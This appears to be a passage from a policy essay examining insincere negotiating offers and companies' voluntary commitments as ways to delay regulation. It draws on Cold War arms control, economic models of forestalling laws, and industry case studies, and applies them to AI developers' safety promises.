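For several years the officials who expected a stalemate were right. Reagan's directive contained no fallback position, and Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, had almost no room to explore a compromise. He explored one anyway in the summer of 1982 with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, but the plan failed. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reports that Nitze would have given up the Pershing II, the faster of the two new American missiles, and kept some cruise missiles.

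That December the Soviet Union was proposing a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side in Europe, counting British and French forces in the Western total. The White House objected that this would preserve the Soviet monopoly in longer-range missiles of this kind (Speakes, 1982, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on United States-Soviet Union Negotiations*). American missiles began arriving in Europe at the end of 1983.

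A less ambitious American offer might have produced a limit on missiles in 1982 or 1983. If so, the zero option delayed a modest agreement and later made a much larger one possible. But the Soviet position was also far from anything NATO would accept, so the modest agreement may never have been available.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to end the arms race but at first tied missile cuts to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for space-based missile defences. Reagan refused to limit it. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the two issues, arguing that a weakened Reagan had only two years left in office and that the Soviet Union needed a major initiative to get any agreement in that time. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, agreed the next day. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*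 (2019) shows how quickly a treaty followed.

In April Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he would eliminate the missiles worldwide, include shorter-range ones, and accept more inspection than the Americans were prepared for. Shultz did not accept the offer to eliminate both types worldwide, most likely because his instructions did not allow it. NATO adopted worldwide elimination of both types as its position on 12 June, after a heated debate in which Thatcher had more doubts than any other leader. Gorbachev formally announced his acceptance on 23 July.

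Some American officials then looked for ways to keep part of the force. The Pentagon proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles and handing them to West Germany. Weinberger wanted to keep some missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. Reagan also appealed privately to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, who announced on 26 August that West Germany would give up its own Pershings once the American and Soviet missiles were gone.

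The two governments reached an agreement in principle in mid-September, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169, for a total of 2,692.

American negotiators kept adding conditions, as both governments had done in the 1950s. They demanded that the Soviet Union scrap the new SS-23, although by Soviet figures its range was too short for the treaty to cover. Gorbachev gave up 239 of them over his military's objections. To the Americans' surprise, he also accepted their March 1987 proposal for inspections at "any time and place". In December, in separate talks on long-range weapons, a Soviet marshal offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber. Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." For years, American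 officials had demanded intrusive inspections without thinking much about inspectors at their own bases, because they could rely on the Soviets to refuse.

The 1981 offer constrained the officials who had never wanted it accepted. To refuse in 1987, they would have had to tell European voters that the United States needed missiles it had been offering to give up for six years. In the American government's own polls, the British, West Germans, Italians and French all viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan. But the treaty was also a good deal for the United States, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles. And Reagan wanted the treaty, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when whoever made an offer doesn't want it accepted and has the final decision.

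It is also unclear how much the offer influenced Gorbachev's acceptance. Reagan's officials believed that only American strength would win Soviet concessions, and the missiles deployed from 1983 gave Gorbachev something to bargain away. Fischer thinks the officials were wrong about Soviet motives, because Soviet leaders already had strategic, military and financial reasons to end the arms race.

Most offers of this kind probably come to nothing. In 1985 Soviet officials drafted a programme for abolishing all nuclear weapons, but no abolition treaty followed. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, the officials saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept and expected a propaganda advantage.

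### Inspecting chemical weapons at any place and time

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva with a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. Its main new provision was challenge inspection, which would let one member demand that inspectors visit a suspected site in another member's territory at short notice. Bush called for inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal".

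The draft itself was narrower, providing for unimpeded access to places controlled by the inspected country's government, according to a U.S. Army article. The Soviet state owned almost all of the country's industry, so this rule would have opened nearly every Soviet factory while exempting many private American ones. Soviet commentators accused the United States of trying to prevent an agreement. The one-sided wording gives the accusation some support but does not establish what the Americans intended. Even some American allies thought the inspections too intrusive. The later negotiating text removed the imbalance by extending challenge inspection to both military and civilian sites.

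In August 1987, weeks after accepting the zero option, the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspection. Until that year it had not admitted having chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. By December, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviets had, "contrary to expectations", agreed to all the major provisions of the 1984 verification plan, though many important details remained open.

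In the summer of 1991, with Bush now president, the United States retreated from its own demand and proposed looser rules for challenge inspection. Britain, Australia and Japan co-sponsored the proposal, while France and Canada led the opposition. China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution complained that Bush, who had demanded inspections everywhere, was now arguing against intrusive ones.

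The final system used "managed access", which means a country must let inspectors in but can negotiate how much they see. The country may also cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

The American retreat doesn't prove that the 1984 demand was a joker. An official could sincerely have wanted inspection everywhere in 1984 and changed his mind once he had to plan for foreign inspectors at American military sites. The retreat also seems to have helped the talks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratifying the treaty, credits the retreat and Bush's promise never to use chemical weapons with speeding up the negotiations. The Americans had demanded stricter inspection than they would accept themselves, and the talks ended in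 a binding treaty with weaker inspection.

Challenge inspections dominated the talks, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. International inspectors do regularly visit declared sites. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found an open accusation too confrontational. The lack of requests is consistent with both explanations.

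### Five conditions

The table compares the two treaties with three of the stalled efforts: the force ceilings of 1955, the disarmament principles of 1961, and the talks on a complete nuclear test ban.

| Condition | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Stalled talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific text already on the table | Yes, from 1981 | Yes, from 1984 | Force figures in 1955; only principles in 1961 |
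| Leaders who wanted a result | Yes, by 1987 | Yes, by 1991 | Doubtful in 1955; probable for a test ban by 1963 |
| Agreed verification | Yes | Yes, after the Americans loosened it | No |
| A cost to walking away | High | Moderate | Low for a government that kept talking |
| A deadline | The end of Reagan's term | No firm one for most of the talks | No |

The clearest difference between the treaties and the stalled talks is verification. Both treaties had an inspection system that the parties accepted, and none of the stalled talks did. The partial test ban of 1963 also fits this pattern, because it needed no inspectors. A specific text matters less than it might seem, since the 1955 talks stalled despite having exact force figures.

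How much a government is harmed by walking away depends on how it does so. In the 1950s, governments could agree in principle and add a condition with little harm to themselves, but Gorbachev removed that option in 1987 by accepting the conditions. A deadline helped persuade him to act, but the chemical weapons talks took more than eight years from the American draft to signature, so a treaty can evidently be reached without a deadline.

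A few chosen cases cannot establish a cause, and these two are closely related because the same Soviet leader made both concessions within a few weeks. His arrival changed the Soviet position on inspection, put someone who wanted a result in charge, and made it harder for the Americans to walk away. It is impossible to say which of these changes mattered most, or whether they all resulted from Soviet economic trouble. A proper test would start from a list of offers that one side expected the other to refuse, including the many that historians have forgotten because they were refused.

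### Why companies are different

An insincere offer is riskier for a company than for a state in one respect, because a company cannot veto a law. States negotiate rules for themselves, so the INF Treaty still needed Reagan's signature and the Senate's approval even after Gorbachev had accepted every important American term. If an AI developer proposes compulsory outside audits believing that nobody will take up the idea, legislators can write the audits into law, and the developer cannot stop them by placing a "reservation" on its proposal, as Stassen did in 1955.

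The second difference favours the company, which can lobby the body that makes the rules. When the United States wanted weaker chemical inspections, it had to put a proposal to other governments in Geneva, and newspapers reported who supported it. A company can praise outside audits in public and ask legislators in private to remove them from a bill, or leave that request to a trade association. The company keeps the credit for its offer, and the public may never learn that the company helped to defeat it.

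When a company makes an offer it does not want accepted, its risk depends on what the legislature does. The risk is small if the company expects no law, or expects to be able to weaken one. But if a strict law is likely, legislators may use the offer for part of its text.

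## Why companies may volunteer in order to avoid a law: models and experiments

Volunteering to follow a standard can save a company money if it makes a law less likely, even though the company starts paying at once and the law might never have passed anyway. Economists usually call this preemption, but that word has another meaning in American law, so forestalling is clearer. They have modelled it since the 1990s, mostly with factory pollution in mind. The models show when forestalling would save a company money, and later experiments tested whether voters, activists and officials respond as the company would hope.

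### The most a company will pay to avoid a law

The basic argument comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A company and a regulator negotiate under a legislative threat, meaning the probability the company assigns to a law passing if the company does nothing. If the law would cost the company 100 and the company sees a 40% chance of it passing, its expected loss is 40. It will therefore accept any agreement that rules out the law and costs less than 40.

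The public can gain from such a deal too, because the last units of pollution are usually the most expensive to remove. Suppose that removing *q* units costs the company *q*², and that each unit removed is worth 20 to the public. The best total is 10 units, which cost 100 to remove and are worth 200. A law requiring 10 units, with a 40% chance of passing, removes 4 units on average and costs the company 40 on average. If the company spends that 40 for certain, it can remove 6.3 units. The regulator would accept as few as 2.3 units, which are worth as much to society, after costs, as a 40% chance of the law. The two sides would settle somewhere between 2.3 and 6.3 units, so the agreement may remove more or less than the law's average of 4.

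In a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that when there is only one company, an agreement that suits both sides always exists. A higher chance of legislation generally produces more clean-up under the agreement. If the chance is high enough, clean-up can reach the best level for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

The model therefore predicts that companies will make their most demanding promises when a law looks most likely. However, Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed. A company in their model can avoid the law by making a deal with the regulator, but it cannot reduce legislators' interest in passing one by behaving well, which is the effect that matters most for delay.

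### How a promise can lower the chance of a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, dropped that assumption. Consumers in their model want regulation, but organising a campaign for it is expensive, so a company can discourage them from campaigning by giving them part of what they want in advance. This resembles earlier economic models in which an established company keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable, except that here the company discourages political opponents from campaigning by making them better off.

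When a company forestalls a law by volunteering weaker measures, the people who would have campaigned for the law can end up better off, while others who would have benefited from it end up worse off. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 30. They would campaign and end up 20 ahead. If the company volunteers measures worth 21 to them, the law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign and end up 21 ahead. People outside the group would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign, so they get the smaller benefit of the voluntary measures and save nothing.

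Maxwell and his colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when membership grew. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies do more when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show whether the cuts then prevented any laws. Growing membership may also have led to cuts for other reasons, for example by making local customers or employees harder to please.

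A promise can weaken the people who write the law as well as the people who demand it. In Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the company moves first and cleans up some amount *r* on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail, it asks the legislature for a law. Getting one takes effort, because the regulator has to show that the pollution is harmful and that the law would not ruin the company. It chooses the chance of success *p* at which a little more effort costs as much as it is worth:

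γ′(*p*) = *U*(*q*\*) − *U*(*r*)

Here γ(*p*) is the cost of the effort, *U* is the net benefit to society, and *q*\* is the best level of clean-up. The more the company has already done, the less a law would add and the less effort the regulator makes.

In the pollution example, suppose the regulator's effort costs 125*p*², where *p* is the chance of a law. If the company does nothing, a law would add 100 in net benefit, and the regulator pushes until the chance reaches 40%. If the company first removes 3 units, at a cost of 9, a law would add only 49, and the regulator stops at about 20%. The company then expects to pay about 27 in total if the talks fail, down from 40. A regulator who bargains hard can therefore get the company to remove only 5.2 units instead of 6.3, and the net benefit to society falls from 86 to 77.

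Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that volunteering early reduces welfare when an agreement follows, because the company volunteers to weaken the threat behind the agreement. When the regulator can only seek a law, volunteering early improves welfare. In the example, the expected benefit rises from 20 to 56 because the public keeps the 3 units even if the law fails.

These results depend on the order of events and on what the regulator can affect. In a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, which Fleckinger and Glachant discuss, the attempt at legislation comes before the agreement, and the government subsidises the agreement. Volunteering early makes society better off in that model. Fleckinger and Glachant also find that volunteering early makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not its chance of passing.

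A more basic assumption in most of these models is that the regulator wants what is best for society and the legislature gets in the way. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge the awkward implication that one might as well abolish the legislature and let the regulator decide. Hansen's 1999 model reverses the roles. The regulator is politically biased, and the legislature, which wants what is best for society, might pass a law. The regulator and the company may then both want an agreement that keeps the matter away from legislators. If President Trump is more sympathetic to AI developers than Congress is, this model describes the September 2026 accord better than the models with a benevolent regulator do.

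### How much delay a cheap programme can buy

None of this yet shows how long a voluntary programme might delay a law. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 a year and has a 40% chance of passing at the end of each year. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 years. The company can start a voluntary programme that costs 10 a year until the law passes. If the programme cuts the yearly chance to 20%, the average wait becomes 5 years. On average, the company avoids 2.5 years of the law, saving 250, and spends 50 on 5 years of the programme, for a net gain of 200.

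The programme could also bring the law sooner, perhaps by showing legislators that the measures are affordable. If the yearly chance of the law rises to 50%, it arrives after 2 years on average. The company then pays 50 for an extra half-year of the law and 20 for 2 years of the programme, which leaves it 70 worse off.

| Yearly chance of the law with the programme | Average wait (years) | Saved by delay | Spent on the programme | Net gain |
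|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 83 | 33 | 50 |
| 36% | 2.8 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 40% (no effect) | 2.5 | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| 50% | 2 | −50 | 20 | −70 |

The break-even point is surprisingly close to no effect. A programme that costs a tenth as much as the law pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance by more than a tenth, from 40% to below 36%. In general, if the programme costs *c* a year, the law costs *C*, and the programme changes the yearly chance from *p* to *p*′, the company gains when

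*c* / *C* < 1 − *p*′ / *p*.

A company could reasonably volunteer in the hope of lowering the yearly chance of a law by four percentage points, but outside researchers would find it very hard to tell, even after years of study, whether it had done so.

The same arithmetic applies to the public. If the law is worth *B* a year to the public and the programme is worth *b*, the public is better off with the programme when *b* / *B* is greater than 1 − *p*′ / *p*. With the chance cut from 40% to 20%, the programme must be worth more than half as much as the law. If the law is worth 150 a year and the programme only 15, the public gains 75 from five years of the programme but loses 375 from the delay.

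So both sides can gain only if the voluntary programme delivers a larger share of the law's benefits than of the law's costs. That is plausible for pollution, because companies take the cheapest measures first and these may remove much of the harm. The cost of writing and publishing an AI safety framework is fairly easy to estimate, but it is harder to estimate what share of the risk the framework removes.

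The example leaves out discounting, meaning the lower weight that people give to later costs and benefits. It also assumes that every law hurts the company, but some companies do better under a law because it hurts their competitors more. The economist Vincenzo Denicolò argued in 2008 that a company may exceed its legal duties to bring on a tougher rule and raise its rivals' costs. Suppose the law in the example would leave the company 60 a year better off once it had taken customers from its rivals. The programme that raises the yearly chance of the law to 50% would then bring those gains forward by half a year. That is worth 30 and the programme costs 20, so the company would have reason to volunteer in order to get the law sooner.

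### Promises that a company can break

The models so far assume that the company keeps its promise. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, started from the observation that almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. If the company breaks its word, the regulator can only ask the legislature for the law it had agreed not to seek. That punishment comes later, and the company may have weakened it by lobbying.

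In his model the company offers campaign contributions to a legislator who cares about both money and social welfare. With the earlier pollution figures and a legislator who weighs the two equally, the law requires the company to remove 5 units of pollution, half of the best level. The company spends 25 on clean-up and 25 on contributions, so the law costs it 50. If it could make a binding agreement instead, it would accept one costing up to 50, which would remove about 7 units. The agreement could therefore be stricter than the law, because the company would spend on clean-up what it would otherwise spend on lobbying.

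When the agreement is not binding, the company compares the cost of keeping its promise today with the cost of a law later. It complies only if

*C*(*B*) ≤ δ[*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)].

*C*(*B*) is the cost of the promised clean-up, *C*(*L*) is the cost of the clean-up the law would require, *x*(*L*) is the campaign contribution, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, the company gives to later costs. If δ is 0.9, the company will keep a promise that costs up to 45 and removes up to 6.7 units. If δ is 0.4, it will keep one that costs up to 20 and removes up to 4.5 units, which is less than the law would require.

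An impatient company can also sign a stricter agreement with no intention of complying, "just to postpone legislative action". It pays 50 for the law either way, but signing delays the payment. In this model, any company that prefers later costs to immediate ones does better by signing than by refusing, whether or not it intends to comply. The regulator therefore can't infer a company's intentions from its signature alone.

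Lobbying has two opposing effects in Glachant's results. A legislature that lobbyists can easily sway passes weaker laws, which is a reason to prefer an agreement. But a weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement, so companies are more likely to break it. The second effect is stronger for a patient company, which takes later punishment seriously, so agreements do better than laws when the legislature resists lobbying. The first effect is stronger for an impatient company, so agreements do better when the legislature gives in easily. The agreement falls short of the best outcome for society in both cases. A year earlier, in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), Glachant had found that agreements always improved on the law. Much of the change comes from his later assumption that companies can break their promises.

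For AI, this means that when the president or Congress is unlikely to enact a law, companies don't need to promise as much and risk less by breaking their promises.

Delay can arise even before anyone makes a promise. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad modelled a company, a regulator and activists who can start a boycott, each deciding at every moment whether to act or wait. They found that the possibility that the company will regulate itself saves administrative costs "but also leads to delays". The game is a war of attrition, like Fearon's model of governments holding out for better treaty terms. A regulator who thinks the company may soon act has a reason to wait, and so does a company that sees the regulator hesitate, even if both are sincere.

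A boycott makes a company more likely to regulate itself when no regulator is there to act, but when there is one, Egorov and Harstad showed in an earlier version of their paper that a boycott makes a public rule more likely, which is why activists continue it. The company then regulates itself to forestall the rule. A critic who keeps up the pressure after a company has made a promise may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the promise was a good one.

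Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the difference between the United States, which has more self-regulation and activism, and Europe, which has more public regulation. But this comparison cannot show that voluntary rules prevent laws, because activists often turn to companies because they have already given up on the legislature. If American activists campaign against supermarkets because Congress is deadlocked, voluntary standards will be common where laws are rare, even if the standards have no effect on Congress. Experiments can avoid this problem, because the researcher decides who hears about a company's promise.

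### How many companies have to join

A law usually covers a whole industry, so if a few companies forestall it, the others benefit without contributing. Segerson and Miceli found that the temptation to leave the effort to others can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that some companies still have a reason to join an agreement.

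Suppose ten companies would each lose 100 under the tax, and meeting the target costs 420 in total. If five companies split that cost, each pays 84 and is 16 better off than under the tax, while the other five pay nothing. If one of the five left, the remaining four would have to pay 105 each, which is more than they would lose under the tax, so they would give up and the tax would be imposed. Each of the five knows this, so all five stay.

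Five willing companies could meet a government's target and still fail to prevent a law. The government may not care which companies meet the target, but voters might object strongly if half of the industry is doing nothing.

### An experiment on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the forestalling argument in experiments on three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists reached through the conservation organisation Audubon, and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured the effect on support for government regulation. According to Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the experiments covered six environmental issues, and one of the possible laws was a ban on all plastic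 packaging for food and drink.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a working paper a year earlier, Malhotra and colleagues had made the stronger claim that the response appeared "only when nearly all companies" took part. In either case, a programme that covers only part of an industry is a much less reliable way to forestall a law.

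Voters, activists and officials each match a step in the models. Legislators who want to be re-elected will press less hard for a law if voters lose interest. In the model of Maxwell and his colleagues, activists decide whether a campaign is worth running. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, officials decide how hard to push. A modest programme reduced demand for a strict law even among activists and officials, who know more about regulation than voters do. This makes the result harder to dismiss than an effect on voters alone, since voters seldom follow the details.

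The results for activists still may not apply to other groups or issues. Audubon is a mainstream conservation group, and its members may be more willing to trust companies than people who blockade pipelines are. All six issues were also environmental. A shopper can see whether a supermarket has stopped using plastic, but few people could tell whether an AI developer had tested a model properly. They might therefore give AI companies less credit for a promise, or they might have to take the company's word.

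Because complete participation is important, companies have a reason to recruit their rivals. A company that volunteers alone bears the cost and may get little political benefit, while one that persuades the rest of the industry to join gets a larger benefit. Recruiting rivals ought to be easier in frontier AI than in plastic packaging, because so few companies train the most capable models. But it is unclear which companies a voter would count as the industry. Six companies signed the White House accord, while 20 had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

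### Experiments that point the other way

Dana and Nadler, two law professors at Northwestern University, set out two opposing predictions about how people react when a company adopts a policy on, for example, sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. People might conclude that the private sector is dealing with the problem, so no law is necessary. Or the policy might draw their attention to a problem they had not thought of as needing a law. In two studies, Dana and Nadler measured how news of a change in corporate practice affected public support for legislation that would make the practice compulsory.

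Dana and Nadler found that an announcement can increase support for the law, and that the effect varies with people's politics. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

The two sets of experiments tested support for different laws, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws much stricter than what the companies had volunteered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies had already done. Someone who hears that supermarkets have stopped selling eggs from caged hens could consistently become more willing to ban cages and lose interest in a stricter law on how farmers treat animals. If so, a voluntary standard hastens a law that copies it and delays a law that goes beyond it.

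This would be consistent with the removal of outside evaluators from the California and New York laws, though the fierce opposition to them could by itself explain the removal.

The number of companies taking part might also explain the difference. When every company has joined, a law seems to add little. When only a few have, the public learns that the practice is affordable and that other companies still refuse to adopt it, which is a good argument for a law. The politics of the issue may matter too. Dana and Nadler studied politically contested practices, and someone who usually distrusts regulation might take a large company's support as a sign that a rule is reasonable, while a committed environmentalist might take it as a sign that the rule is too lenient on the company. An experiment could tell these explanations apart by varying the strictness of the law and the number of companies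 separately, with participants from across the political spectrum.

A company does not need to know which explanation is right before it volunteers. In the worked example, it gains 200 if the programme halves the yearly chance of a law and loses 70 if the programme raises that chance to 50%. If those are the only two outcomes, the company gains on average by volunteering unless the probability of the second is above about 74%. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss because a law can come only a little sooner than 2.5 years from now but can come much later.

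### From a survey answer to a law

Both sets of experiments measured what people said they supported, which is several steps away from passing a law. Public opinion mostly affects the first stage of lawmaking, when a subject competes for a place on the agenda. It has less influence over how definitions are drafted, the order of committee votes or the date a law takes effect, and companies lobby at all of those points.

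How much a fall in public support lowers the chance of a law depends on the initial level of support and the political situation. If 80% of voters want a law and a voluntary programme reduces that to 70%, a legislator who was going to vote for it probably still will. The same ten-point fall could change the legislator's vote if support starts at 55% and the legislator faces a close election. If the legislature is deadlocked for other reasons, the chance of a law may be close to zero whatever voters think, so a company's promise would cause little or no further delay.

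## What happened when other industries endorsed standards

Surveys cannot show how long a promise delays a law, so this section looks at industries where the promise is decades old. European carmakers and American websites promised to regulate themselves, and general binding rules came late or not at all. DuPont and Philip Morris instead asked for binding rules and eventually got them.

### European cars: 140 grams by 2008

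In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, adopted a strategy to reduce carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from cars. The strategy relied on voluntary promises from carmakers, and on consumer information and taxes that would steer buyers towards cleaner models. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 g of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009, according to the preamble of the European Union (2009) regulation that later set a binding limit.

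DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions* lists the 1995 average as 186 g, so emissions had to fall by about 2.2% a year for thirteen years. According to ICCT, a research group on clean transport, they fell by 0.6% to 2.2% a year between 1998 and 2006, so even in their best year carmakers only just managed the average pace they needed.

The carmakers may well have meant what they promised. ACEA's president, Bernd Pischetsrieder, called the target extremely demanding and said manufacturers were determined to meet it. But the target applied to the average across all members' cars, and the ICCT notes that no binding agreement divided the work among them. If ten carmakers had equal sales and one cut its average by 10 g, that company would pay the whole cost and the industry's average would fall by 1 g.

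The campaign group Transport & Environment wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009) that by 2006 it was "already quite clear" that the industry would miss the target. In February 2007 the Commission acknowledged some progress towards 140 g but concluded that the Union would miss its own objective of 120 g by 2012 without further measures, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). Legislators adopted that regulation on 23 April 2009. It set an average limit of 130 g, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015, with a target of 95 g from 2020, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. Carmakers therefore faced no binding limit until 2012, 14 years after their promise, and that limit was looser than the 120 g the Commission had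 wanted for that year.

The regulation took about 26 months from the Commission's conclusion to its adoption. If legislators had started in 1998 and worked at the same speed, they would have finished around the end of 2000, so the promise might account for roughly eight years of delay. I would treat that as a maximum, because it assumes that European governments would have accepted a binding limit in 1998, and because the Commission had already chosen the voluntary route in 1995, three years before ACEA made its promise.

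The promise also helped bring about the law that replaced it. It specified a numerical target, a date and an official test method, which the European Commission (2010) later used to conclude that the strategy had only partly achieved its aims. According to Transport & Environment, the carmakers' failure inspired the binding targets. A vaguer promise, such as one to make "continued progress", would have been much harder to break and might have lasted longer.

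### American websites and the privacy law that never came

In the late 1990s, American internet companies wanted to protect their customers' privacy through self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accepted this approach at first and surveyed websites to check progress. In 1998, the FTC found that 97% of the 111 most popular sites collected personal information and 71% disclosed something about their practices, while only 16% of financial sites disclosed anything. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one that year.

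For everyone else the FTC waited. In July 1999 it found that fair information practices were still not widespread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Privacy Protection*. In May 2000 it gave up on self-regulation alone and asked Congress for a law with four duties: sites would have to tell people what they collected, give them choices about its use, let them see their own data and keep it secure. Only 20% of the most-visited sites already did all four, InternetNews reported in *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation*. (This can't be set against the 71% of 1998 to show a decline, because a site could count towards the earlier figure by disclosing almost anything.)

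The commissioners approved the report by three votes to two, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Orson Swindle, who voted against it, called it "embarrassingly flawed" in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Privacy Online* and objected that the FTC was abandoning an approach it had accepted. Thomas Leary, who also voted against it, was more critical of the websites. In his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he warned that consumers might take the mere mention of privacy as a sign that a site protected it. He supported a law on disclosure, but not everything the majority wanted.

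At a hearing three days after the report's release, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in at least a duty to give notice, though they had no specific bill before them, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*. In October 2001, after the presidency had changed hands, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request for a law and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. By May 2025, 25 years after the FTC's request, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, though California and many other states had passed their own. Federal bills had stalled in 2022 and 2024, partly over whether they would preempt state laws and whether individuals could sue.

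Self-regulation can explain the first part of this wait better than the rest. The FTC held off from 1998 to 2000 to give the companies a chance. After that, Congress had an official finding that self-regulation was not enough but still did not act. The companies' promises kept some influence after 2000 because the dissenting commissioners had pointed to recent improvements, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. But a change of chairman and a long dispute over state laws would probably have stopped a bill anyway.

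The children's law suggests that a voluntary programme can't easily delay a narrow duty that protects a sympathetic group. Congress passed the law within months, while the FTC was still relying on websites to protect adults voluntarily.

### What Responsible Care delivered

A voluntary programme that delays a law may still be good for the public if companies do enough under it. The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme its members were required to join.

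Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required each company to keep reducing its waste but let the company decide by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own compliance, no outside check was required, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

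King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of the same size in the same part of the industry. A company's score therefore depended on how well it ran its plants rather than on whether it made dirty products.

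Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison is a weak test because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had been members from the start.

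King and Lenox also found that the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start and the comparison less damning than it seems.

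King and Lenox measured pollution, so their results don't directly show whether Responsible Care delayed a law. But they help show how much any delay harmed the public. If members did no more under the programme than they would have done without it, the public gained nothing from their membership during any delay.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. If he is right, a programme that removes the threat of a law also removes one of its members' reasons to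 comply.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but meanwhile asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science.

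This promise was of a kind that delays regulation, because DuPont agreed in principle to stop making CFCs if they caused significant ozone loss but did not say how much loss would count as significant. The American government phased out most CFCs in spray cans anyway. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed further restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped to organise a lobby against them. The company then stopped paying for research on substitutes, because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal.

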